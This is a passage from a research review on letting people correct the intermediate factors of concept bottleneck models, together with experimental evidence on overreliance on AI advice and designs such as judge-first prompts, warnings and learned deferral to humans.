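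Their supplement weakens this argument. For emails, removing the people who never edited raised the odds of a right answer, relative to the unaided group, from 1.65 to 2.04 (24%). For birds, it raised them from 1.98 to 2.69 (36%). The email improvement was smaller but still sizable, and on the emails that the system misclassified, the people who edited did about as well as the group that could only see the factors. Since edits had no measurable effect on accuracy from one email to the next, carefulness is a plausible explanation for at least the email increase.

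A different result in the supplement is better evidence that editing helped on birds. Among people who edited at least once, the odds of a right answer were 2.9 times as high on the birds where they edited as on the birds where they didn't. The analysis adjusts for differences between people and between photographs, so the result can't be explained only by careful people editing more and answering better. But the same person may look more closely at some birds than at others, and both edit more and answer better on those birds. Only an experiment that randomly allowed or blocked edits for each item could settle this.

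The benefit also extended to birds the system had classified correctly. Removing the passive participants raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on misclassified birds and from 89% to 91% on the others. Bogani and colleagues write that the improvement was mainly on misclassified birds, but there were four times as many correctly classified ones. By these rounded figures, the correctly classified birds contributed 1.6 percentage points to the overall gain in accuracy, and the misclassified birds contributed 1.0.

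Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable factors are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the factors are easy to judge, and people use the editing feature. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The bird task was less familiar than the email task, had clearer factors, and used photographs instead of text, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered. A test with unfamiliar emails or with vague factors for birds could separate the effects of familiarity and clarity.

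### More accurate factors without more accurate decisions

Furby and colleagues repeated Koh and colleagues' test, using people's edits instead of true values. In most groups, the edits maintained or improved the accuracy of the factors. The recomputed decisions usually stayed about as accurate or got worse. They improved or held steady only in blackjack with the weaker system.

The clinicians' edits changed the system's diagnosis only 14 times out of 93. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and the system rely on different factors. If so, clinicians correct the factors they consider important, but the decision stage gives those factors little weight.

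The experiments can't rule out several other explanations. About half of the clinicians' edits and two-thirds of the players' edits were exploratory. A player who sets the total to a false value to see what happens makes the decision worse on purpose, and the test counts the result as a failed correction. The stronger blackjack system was right on almost 99% of hands, so almost any change to its suggestion would have made it worse.

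The skin system may also have been hard for anyone to correct. As described above, setting factors to their true values made decisions worse in some of the systems that Shin and colleagues trained on the same dataset, with 22 factors chosen by the same rule. On photographs where the clinicians edited any factors, they edited an average of only 2.5. Bird systems often needed far more edits than that, even with true values.

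These explanations have different remedies. If clinicians and the system disagree about which factors matter, designers could show the weights or train the decision stage to follow clinical practice. If the factors are insufficient, designers need to add more. If people were only exploring, a separate mode for hypothetical changes may be enough to keep their experiments from overwriting the factors. Simulating perfect corrections on the same ten photographs would have helped to distinguish the first two explanations by showing how much the decisions could improve.

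Editing a factor could also improve a clinician's own accuracy without improving the system's, because she can learn from an edit without accepting the recomputed diagnosis. If changing "scale" leaves the diagnosis at melanoma, for instance, she learns that the system doesn't depend on that factor and may trust the diagnosis more or less as a result. But the clinicians who edited were no more accurate than those who didn't, so the experiment gives little sign of this benefit either.

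### Confidence and trust

Editable factors made people more confident only in the unfamiliar bird task. Their median confidence in that task, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 4 with editable factors and 3 without support. Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference between groups in the email task.

The researchers measured trust with eight questions and found no significant differences on the overall score. When they left out people who never edited, one question did show a difference, with people who had edited agreeing less than the label-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, the medians were 3.5 for people who had edited and 4 for the label-only group on emails, and 4 and 5 on birds. One plausible reason is that people who check the factors discover how often the factors are wrong. On the 59 test photographs, the bird encoder's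 precision and recall imply that about 39% of its factor values disagreed with the dataset's labels, although the system named 81% of the birds correctly. Some of these disagreements may come from the species-wide labels rather than the encoder.

Visible errors of this kind could lead people to reject a correct decision. In an exploratory analysis of the birds the system had classified correctly, Bogani and colleagues found that people who could only see the factors tended to reject the label more often when more factors were wrong, while people who could edit the factors didn't. Perhaps the people who could edit corrected the wrong factors, saw that the decision stayed the same and kept their confidence in it. This remains a hypothesis, because the difference between the two groups was only just significant and neither group's trend was significant on its own.

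Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often the clinicians agreed with the system. On photographs where the clinicians made no edits, they agreed with its diagnosis 81.8% of the time, more often than it was right. On photographs where they did edit, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing helped the clinicians trust the system to the right degree.

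But disagreement could also have caused the edits, since clinicians have more reason to edit when they already disagree with the diagnosis. An agreement rate that matches the system's accuracy also doesn't show that clinicians' trust was well placed. If the system is right 70% of the time, a clinician who agrees with a random 70% of its diagnoses matches its accuracy but gains nothing from the match.

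Agreement can also rise automatically, because one measure counts a person as agreeing if her answer matches any decision the system displayed while she was editing. With only two diagnoses, a single edit that reverses the decision guarantees agreement. The blackjack results are better evidence because they also include a measure of agreement with the final suggestion alone. On hands where players edited, agreement rose from 76.7% with the original suggestion to 83.3% with the final one. Among players who used the stronger system, this didn't come with more correct moves. Furby and colleagues warn that editing can lead to overreliance among people who don't know the task well.

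The clinicians' comments suggest that many made little use of the factors. A third of them questioned what the factors meant or whether they were useful, and one wrote that the system might be helpful for students or doctors outside dermatology. Others found it hard to diagnose from a photograph without the patient's history, which the system didn't have either.

### Editing in recommendation, search and model repair

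People have had more success with editable factors that describe their own interests. Furby reviews an experiment in which 20 people edited a list of topics that a system had inferred from a set of documents. The system then recommended other documents, and the edits improved these recommendations by 20–47%, depending on the measure. A comparison system that matched documents by similarity improved by 18–40% when people adjusted it. Most of the gain may therefore come from giving feedback of any kind rather than from editing readable factors.

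*Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024) reports that editing profiles also improved search results, in a test where two computer scientists judged 45 queries. Both tasks avoid a major difficulty of medical images, where the person making corrections has to detect features that the encoder may also have missed. A person looking for papers already knows which topics interest her. She can also judge the new results directly, which a patient who edits a sign on her own x-ray can't do.

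*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes another experiment, in which 30 people edited whole models by removing factors that made no sense for a class. The models had learned from images that differed from those they would later classify. For example, a factor that often accompanied a class in the training images might not accompany it in the new ones. Participants removed an average of 3.65 factors in about 34 seconds, without seeing the model's accuracy before or after. Their edits improved accuracy on the new images.

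Like the single instruction to ignore grey described earlier, each removal applied to all later images, so nobody had to check the images one by one.

More interaction doesn't always help. Furby also describes a test in which people could redirect a system's attention to different parts of an image instead of seeing a fixed explanation. Participants were correct about 73% of the time whether they could redirect the system or saw the fixed explanation, and they often agreed with the system even when it was wrong.

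## Why visible reasoning does not ensure that mistakes are caught

In the experiments with editable factors, people left most of the wrong factors unchanged, although the system displayed every one. Showing people how a system reaches its output can even make its mistakes harder to notice. The best evidence for this is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

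### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Four groups also had help from a simple statistical model. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its predicted price. The predicted price was the same in all four groups for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed. A fifth group worked without a model.

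The two-fact formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The longer formula keeps these numbers and adds a term for each of the other six facts. Both formulas work reasonably well on ordinary apartments, but they add $350,000 for every extra bathroom, even if the apartment has only one bedroom. The researchers exploited this by inventing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the two-fact formula gives a price of $1,516,000. A sensible person should estimate a much lower price.

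People who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The published statistics imply a gap of about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations. The gap is small, but most advocates of transparency would expect the opposite effect. A second experiment, with all prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, found a larger gap of 0.34 standard deviations.

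For ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. People estimated ordinary prices more accurately with a model than without one, though they would have done better still by copying its predictions. But for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one. The two-fact formula priced that apartment at $1,190,000, and it sold for $649,000.

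### Two follow-up experiments

In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve test apartments before they learned there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The gap between the two presentations disappeared.

This suggests that estimating first helped people notice the odd apartment, but another change could explain the result. In the earlier experiments, participants gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's output. A participant who knew the formula would guess that output well, so she would be looking at an inflated number. In the third experiment, participants were looking at their own earlier estimate of the price instead.

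The fourth experiment removed both numbers from the screen, and the gap returned. For the unusual apartments, half the participants also saw a red message that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. With the message, it no longer mattered whether people saw the formula. For the apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the table shows how much closer people stayed to the model's price if they saw the formula. The figures are calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

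| Experiment | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| New York prices | 0.19 |
| Prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| Own estimates first | 0.01 |
| No earlier estimate, no message | 0.37 |
| No earlier estimate, message | 0.00 |

On an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the message reduced the gap from 0.35 to 0.16, and the gap was no longer significant. On average, the message also moved people's estimates about a third of a standard deviation away from the model's price. But it appeared only on apartments the researchers had designed to fool the model. A real detector would miss some odd cases and flag some ordinary ones.

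### The difference from correcting factors

The facts about the apartments were correct, but the formula was flawed. Participants could overrule the price but had no wrong facts to correct. Factor correction instead assumes that the decision stage is sound and the factors may be wrong. All the groups saw the same eight facts, so the experiments tested the effect of showing the decision stage, not the factors. The results give designers a reason for caution about showing clinicians the weights behind a diagnosis, since the weights could draw attention away from the photograph.

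An experiment on meals in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) comes closer to factor correction. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a replacement. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, it was because the AI had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Participants could have found this missing factor by comparing the list with the photograph, but they couldn't edit the list.

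On meals that the AI got wrong, people who were immediately shown its list and suggestion picked the right ingredient 8% of the time and the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time. People without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time.

### Four explanations

Researchers use "overreliance" to mean either that people follow a system when it is wrong or that they trust it too much, which may be why they follow it. The table lists this explanation alongside three others.

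| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Information overload: the display takes attention away from the case | Extra detail does harm even if people know the system is wrong, and pointing to the oddity helps |
| Undue trust: people treat the output as evidence that it is right | Wrong advice is worse than no advice, especially if it looks well supported |
| Lack of knowledge: people can't recognise the mistake | People would also fail without advice, and experts catch more mistakes |
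| Low effort: checking costs people more than it seems worth | Higher pay and easier checks reduce overreliance |

Lack of knowledge can't explain the apartment results. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so those who saw the formula knew as much about apartments as the others. People without a model also gave lower prices for the odd apartments. Undue trust can explain why every group with a model overpriced them. It explains the effect of the formula less well, because people who trusted a visible formula more should also have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments.

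Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour overload as the explanation, and the effect of the red message supports it. But if overload were the cause, the eight-fact formula, which puts far more numbers on the screen, should have done the most harm on the odd apartments. It did the most harm on ordinary ones, and on the apartment with three bathrooms the effect of showing the formula didn't depend reliably on its length. The message could also have worked by making the check easier for people who weren't trying hard. Participants received a flat fee, so careful work earned them nothing extra.

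An experiment in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) rules out undue trust more cleanly, because its participants knew the system had made a mistake. Shen and Huang told online workers that an image classifier had mislabelled a photograph and asked them to pick its wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five heat maps of the regions that had influenced the classifier. The maps lowered accuracy from 81% to 73% in one test and from 73% to 63% in another. They may have overloaded or misled people. Most of the drop in accuracy came from photographs where the classifier had confused similar-looking objects or had probably relied on the background.

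There is also direct evidence for low effort. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants, in which task difficulty, explanation difficulty and pay all affected overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations often fail because they don't make the AI's answer easier to check. This would fit Bogani and colleagues' finding of a higher hit rate on birds than on emails, since people can check for a striped chest at a glance.

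These causes can act together. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military traced overreliance to how people divide limited attention. People who trust a system have a reason to direct their attention elsewhere, and a crowded screen leaves them with less attention to divide.

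### Experts who receive wrong advice

Expertise reduces overreliance on AI but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which encouraged trust. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports on a study in which people judged tutoring sessions with an AI's labels. When the label was wrong, tutors gave wrong answers 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%.

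Training physicians to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose version had none.

Visible evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with cited sources. Physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician switched to the wrong answer.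 Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the perceived support at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources. Still, the result suggests that a displayed list of plausible factors can look like support for a wrong diagnosis, even if one of the factors is itself the mistake.

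In another medical experiment, explanations did little to reduce the harm from biased AI predictions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them.

Some studies report much lower rates, partly because they divide by all cases instead of only those where the AI was wrong. In a trial on lung samples, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 12 harmful adoptions of wrong AI output in 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate among them was 10%. That is still low, and it shows that experts can resist most wrong advice on some tasks. But when the rate is calculated over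 all cases, a very accurate system can have a low rate of harm even if people often follow its mistakes.

### Making people judge first

The most common remedy is to make people think before they see the system's answer. *To Trust or to Think* tested three versions, in which participants chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to click to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these designs raised accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong from 8% to 27% and reduced agreement with its wrong choice from 64% to 48%. The three versions didn't differ significantly. Participants using them still did much worse on those meals than participants without AI, and accuracy over all meals barely changed, at 57% compared with 56%. Participants also rated the systems as more complex, at 2.95 instead of 2.64 on a five-point scale.

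In medicine, when the AI's advice is good, physicians who judge a case before seeing it take longer and do worse on some measures. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4. Physicians who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who judged first scored 8.9 percentage points lower than those who saw the AI first. They also took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds when the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions. About 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

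The AI scored 87% on its own, so this trial mostly measured what people lose when good advice is held back. In studies with more wrong advice, people who judged first still relied too much on the AI in some cases. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered first, but more than a third still gave up a correct answer when the model was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample. They then abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected a wrong one after right advice in 29. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

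A first judgement may also be less independent than it seems. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants for an estimate just before showing them each prediction. Those who had seen the two-fact formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's price, even before seeing it. They had probably learned to apply the formula themselves. To keep the first judgements independent, the researchers had to collect them all before introducing the model.

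For a two-step system, judging first would mean a radiologist rates the bone spur before seeing the encoder's value. The encoder saves her work only if she does this for a few selected factors; otherwise it serves only as a second reader.

### Flagging doubtful cases

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of warnings with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained serious, deliberately inserted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

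The trial tested the two cues together, but other evidence suggests that the case-specific one had the larger effect. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI's advice. Seeing the AI's confidence in each answer led people to follow its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong, but people shown a chart of its past performance still tended to follow wrong advice.

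A two-step system could similarly flag factors on which its encoder disagrees with a second, independently trained encoder. This could catch mistakes that the first encoder makes confidently, which a flag based on its own confidence would miss, as long as the second encoder doesn't make the same mistakes.

### Showing less

Showing fewer factors would reduce overload, but the evidence that it helps people catch mistakes is mixed. The shorter apartment formula led to better estimates for ordinary apartments but did not reliably help with unusual ones. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, in which people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. Each suggestion came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, reduced overreliance on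 wrong suggestions.

Designers could also hide the decision and show only the factors. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested something close to this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. However, people who can't judge the decision themselves, such as those who don't know the two sparrows, need a two-step system to make it for them.

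### Requiring confirmation

A stricter design would make the person confirm or change every factor before the decision appears. None of the experiments above compared such a design with one that lacks this step. Chanda and colleagues did make every physician rate each cited source, and reminded them above each rating not to base it on whether the answer seemed correct. The physicians still misjudged some sources, and the check then gave them a reason to accept a wrong answer.

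People also tire of required checks. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give to language models, notes that measures meant to make people think can increase overreliance in some settings and contribute to "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop paying attention to frequent warnings. Confirming factors could have the same effect, because most of them would need no correction. If an encoder gets 91% of its factors right, as the one in the clinicians' experiment did on its test images, a dermatologist who has to confirm 22 factors would answer "correct" about 20 times per photograph. At the 0.7 seconds per factor that Shin and colleagues estimated for birds, she would finish in about 15 seconds, but she may well be clicking without looking.

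## When the person is unsure or wrong

Even a dermatologist who carefully checks all 22 factors will get some wrong and be unsure about others. Each correct value she changes by mistake cancels out one she corrects. Whether her edits make the list of factors more accurate therefore depends partly on how many errors the encoder made.

### The break-even error rate

When a factor can only be yes or no, every edit either repairs a wrong value or spoils a right one. Let e be the share of factors that the encoder gets wrong, h the person's hit rate and a her false-edit rate. After she has finished, the wrong factors are the ones she missed plus the ones she spoiled:

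error after editing = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)a

This is lower than e only if

e > a / (a + h)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Someone who edits wrong factors four times as often as correct ones improves the list if more than a fifth of it is wrong.

Bogani and colleagues measured edit rates that illustrate the condition, although they didn't make this calculation. For emails, the hit rate of 22% and false-edit rate of 9% give a threshold of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.22), or about 29%. For birds, the rates of 33% and 5% give about 13%. If one of the six factors is wrong, editing at these rates would raise the error rate from 16.7% to 20.5% for emails and lower it from 16.7% to 15.3% for birds.

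The email encoder's published precision and recall imply that it got about 10% of its factors wrong on test data, compared with the 39% calculated earlier for birds. At those error rates, editing would do harm on emails but help on birds. However, the items participants saw may have had different error rates. For example, on the birds the system classified correctly, no more than two of the six factors were wrong.

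The calculation also treats every edit as a lasting reversal, although some were only experiments. If people experimented equally often with correct and wrong factors, the true thresholds are lower. For example, if such experiments account for 4 percentage points of each rate, the thresholds fall to 22% for emails and 3% for birds.

Reducing the number of wrong factors doesn't guarantee better decisions, because some factors matter more than others and some edits change a factor's value more. In the system that Bogani and colleagues built, factor values run from −1 to 1, and a click replaces a low-confidence −0.5 with 1. A mistaken click can therefore distort the decision more than a low-confidence mistake by the encoder.

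As encoders improve, people must be more careful for their edits to remain useful. If an encoder gets 2% of its factors wrong and a person finds 22% of those errors, her edits add more errors than they remove if she also changes more than one in 220 of the correct factors.

### Answers that express doubt

A person who isn't sure about a factor could say so instead of guessing. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied corrections in which the person enters a probability, such as 0.7 for "striped chest", and the decision stage uses that number instead of the encoder's.

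The first experiments simulated doubt. In one task, the system counted the ones in ten images of handwritten zeros and ones. A number δ set the amount of doubt. For each image of a one, a program drew a random label between 1 − δ and 1, and for each image of a zero, a label between 0 and δ. It also blended each image with the opposite digit in the same proportion, so the images became as ambiguous as their labels. A second task used chest x-rays with 13 factors, and the system had to decide whether each x-ray was free of findings.

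Models trained only on labels given with full certainty lost much of the benefit of correction, even when the simulated person expressed little doubt. This may be because small doubts add up, as in the counting task. Suppose three of the ten digits are ones, and the decision stage in effect adds up the ten values. If the person is 80% sure of every digit, and right each time, the total is 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.8, closer to four than to three. The sharpest drop Collins and colleagues describe came at δ = 0.6, where the value for a one can fall below 0.5, so the simulated person was sometimes wrong as well as unsure.

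Training on uncertain factor labels restored part of the benefit. It often helped even when the labels were more or less uncertain than the person later was, but too much uncertainty in the labels made the models worse. When the researchers withheld half of the factors from the counting system, corrections lowered the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck model, and lowered it more when the person was unsure.

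Real doubt is harder to enter. The people who first labelled the bird photographs rated their certainty about each group of factors, such as beak shape, as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use these ratings in a correction, a designer has to decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for, and Collins and colleagues found that this choice sometimes changed accuracy greatly. The ratings also don't show which options the person doubts. Someone who can't decide between a dagger-like and a pointed beak may be certain that the beak isn't rounded. Spreading that person's doubt over every beak shape made corrections substantially less useful.

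The researchers therefore collected more detailed answers by asking 89 online workers to label all 28 groups for two photographs each, dragging bars to show how probable they found each option. About half the photographs had been misclassified by all of several trained models, so the set is harder than usual. Models trained on labels that expressed no uncertainty performed poorly with these answers, and training on the older, coarser records of uncertainty recovered only some of the loss. The tests included a program that was given the correct species and each worker's answers in advance, and always entered the most helpful remaining answer. Even with this program, some answers turned a right decision into a wrong one.

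Most of the workers were reasonably well calibrated, which means that the options they rated 70% likely were correct about 70% of the time. A few were far off. The average also overstates their calibration, because rare options such as purple were easy to rate correctly at 0%. Workers tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, perhaps because entering 0 or 100 takes less effort than estimating a number. These errors are partly predictable, and Collins and colleagues suggest that a system could learn to adjust for each person from a few of their answers. They again judged answers against species-wide labels, so some of the apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of unusual birds.

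Recording uncertainty helped in one case. The original x-ray labels mark about 5% of the values as uncertain. Corrections worked better when the researchers entered these values as a number above 0, because the models could then distinguish an uncertain sign from an absent one.

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found that even a moderate share of wrong training labels makes predictions less accurate and later corrections less effective. Guessing while labelling can therefore weaken other people's later corrections.

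### Weighing the person's answer against the encoder's

Collins and colleagues question whether the person's value should always replace the encoder's, since some features aren't visible to anyone. If designers know how often a person is right, they can use Bayes' rule to combine her answer with the encoder's probability:

new odds = old odds × P(her answer if the factor is present) / P(her answer if it is absent)

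Suppose the encoder gives "time pressure" a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. The recipient says "no", and she is right 80% of the time whether the factor is present or absent. The new odds are 7/3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.58, or a probability of 0.37. The table shows the new probability for other cases in which she says "no".

| Person's accuracy | Encoder at 0.7 | Encoder at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
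| 80% | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.93 |

A person who is 80% accurate can overturn a low-confidence "yes" from the encoder but not a high-confidence one. This protects good predictions from the person's mistakes, but it also stops the person from fixing the encoder's high-confidence mistakes, which selection methods are most likely to miss.

The rule assumes that the encoder's probabilities are reliable and that the encoder and the person make mistakes independently. Collins and colleagues suggest that the same factors may be hard for both. If a bird's tail is hidden, the encoder and the person may both guess the most common tail shape, and the rule would then treat their agreement as strong evidence. A combined value such as 0.37 also causes the problem seen in the counting task, unless the designer trains the decision stage on uncertain values or rounds the result to yes or no.

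### Systems that ask

An alternative is to use the person's answer only where she is likely to be more accurate than the encoder. Pugnana and colleagues train a model to make that choice, so nobody has to notice an error first.

Each factor has its own small network with three outputs: "yes", "no" and "ask the person". If "ask" has the highest score, the system asks the person and uses her answer. Otherwise it uses its own. The decision stage receives all these answers, whether from the person or the system, and also has an "ask" output alongside the possible decisions.

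The training goal assigns a charge to each factor. If the network answers, the charge is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If it asks, the charge is λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. (This λ is the price of asking and has nothing to do with the weight on factor labels in joint training.) On average, asking is cheaper when

λ + P(person is wrong) < P(network is wrong)

For example, if the network has a 30% chance of being wrong about "time pressure" and the recipient has a 20% chance, using the recipient's answer lowers the chance of error by 0.10. The system should therefore ask if the penalty for asking is 0.05, but not if it is 0.15.

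The system learns these chances from examples that include both the true value of a factor and the person's own answer. Training can't minimise the charges directly, since a small change to a network usually leaves the number of errors the same. Pugnana and colleagues use a smoother loss with three parts:

- The first part always favours a high score for the true answer.
- The second applies when the person was right. It favours a high score for "ask", less strongly the higher the price.
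- The third applies when the person was wrong. It favours "yes" and "no" over "ask", more strongly the higher the price.

They prove that minimising this loss also minimises the original charges if the networks for the factors and the decision share no adjustable parameters. For photographs, they therefore train one large image network first, freeze it, and then train the small networks separately on its output.

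### Results with inaccurate people

The clearest tests used artificial data and simulated people who were right about each factor 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. Without help, the model got about 84% of the factors and 83% of the decisions right. The table shows a version of the model that could ask about factors but not about the decision, with no penalty for asking.

| Person's accuracy | Factors the system asked about | Factor accuracy | Decision accuracy |
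|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 80% | 56% | 88% | 82% |
| 60% | 3% | 83% | 83% |

The 80% accurate person was less accurate than the model, so factor accuracy would have fallen to 80% if she had answered every question. Accuracy instead rose to 88% because the system asked her about only some of the factors. With the 60% accurate person, the system learned to ask almost no questions.

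However, the more accurate factors led to better decisions only when the person made no mistakes. Pugnana and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible reason is that the training goal counts all factor errors equally, so it can direct questions to factors that hardly affect the decision. Ranking factors by uncertainty can do the same.

Penalizing questions saved the person work with little loss of accuracy. When the person always answered correctly and the penalty was 0.2, the system asked about roughly half of the factors and ended up with about 98% of all factors right, compared with 92% if it had asked about a random half. Decision accuracy was 89%.

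The paper's tables also suggest that data from inaccurate people may make the encoder itself worse, which the paper doesn't discuss. When the penalty for asking was 0.5, the system never asked about a factor. Yet after training with the 60% accurate person, it got only about 81% of the factors right, compared with about 85% for a version that couldn't ask about factors. The gap was smaller with the 80% accurate person and almost absent with the perfect one. A likely cause is the third part of the loss, which raises the scores of both the right and the wrong answer whenever the person was wrong.

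The bird test simulated people more realistically. Pugnana and colleagues generated answers about factors at random, based on how unsure the original annotators had said they were, but assumed that people always knew the species. Factor accuracy levelled off at about 95%. The system was no more accurate on species when it could ask about factors than when it could ask only about the species.

For one photograph of a sparrow, the system asked about five of the 112 factors, including the underparts, which were partly covered by grass. Not all the answers were right, but they changed the system's prediction from the wrong species to the right one. In other photographs, the simulated person gave wrong answers about a belly or an upper tail that the picture didn't show.

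Asking about the decision helped most when the list of factors was incomplete. In a set of everyday photographs, the 16 factors couldn't distinguish a deer from a cat. The system was right 98.4% of the time when it could ask about both factors and decisions, compared with 90.7% when it could ask only about factors. When it could ask about both, it still made about 82% of the decisions itself. Real people gave the answers about decisions, but the researchers assumed perfect answers about the factors.

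Pugnana and colleagues also tried a gradual version of asking for use in joint training:

value = (1 − w) × encoder's value + w × person's value

Here w is the probability the network gives to "ask". If the encoder's value is 0.7, w is 0.6 and the person says "no", the result is 0.28. Unlike Bayes' rule, this formula doesn't need a separate estimate of how accurate the person is, because the network learns w from her past answers. In the artificial tests, joint training gave about the same results as separate training.

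### The data that deferral requires

To learn when to ask a particular person, a system needs a record of her answers to questions with known solutions. At 0.7 seconds per factor, a person would need about 104 hours to label all 112 factors in the 4,796 training photographs of the bird dataset. A smaller sample might be enough, but it would contain few examples of her rarer mistakes. Designers could pool answers from many people, but the system would then learn when to ask an average person. *DeCoDe* (2025) criticises methods that treat deferring to a person as a safe fallback. People differ in expertise and in how well they know a task, so a fixed rule for when to ask can make a system less accurate. Collins and colleagues found that people also differ widely in calibration, which suggests that a fixed rule would not suit everyone.

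The person may also make different mistakes once she sees the system's predictions. If she labelled the training examples without help, the system has learned how often she is wrong when working alone. In use, she may see a predicted grade before she answers a question about a bone spur. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier became much less accurate after seeing wrong suggestions. If the same happened to her, the system would request her input in cases where she is no longer reliable. None of the tests by Pugnana and colleagues could detect this, because their simulated people never saw the system's output.

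Designers can keep conditions closer to those in training by hiding the predicted factors and the decision until the person has answered the system's questions. But then she can't notice mistakes in the factors that the system didn't ask about. If she reviews the whole list afterwards, the break-even condition applies again, and it is harder to meet because the questions have already removed some of the errors. In the test with the 80% accurate person, about 12% of the factors were still wrong after the system asked its questions. That is below both thresholds calculated from the unadjusted edit rates, 29% for emails and 13% for birds, so a reviewer who edited at either pair of rates would have made the list worse.

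## Checking factors that a language model extracts from text

Most of the systems described so far read images, but in law and public administration the input is usually a file of documents. A general-purpose language model can serve as the encoder by filling in a list of factors from the text, and formal rules then compute the decision. Because the model doesn't learn its factors from the decisions, it is less prone to reasoning shortcuts.

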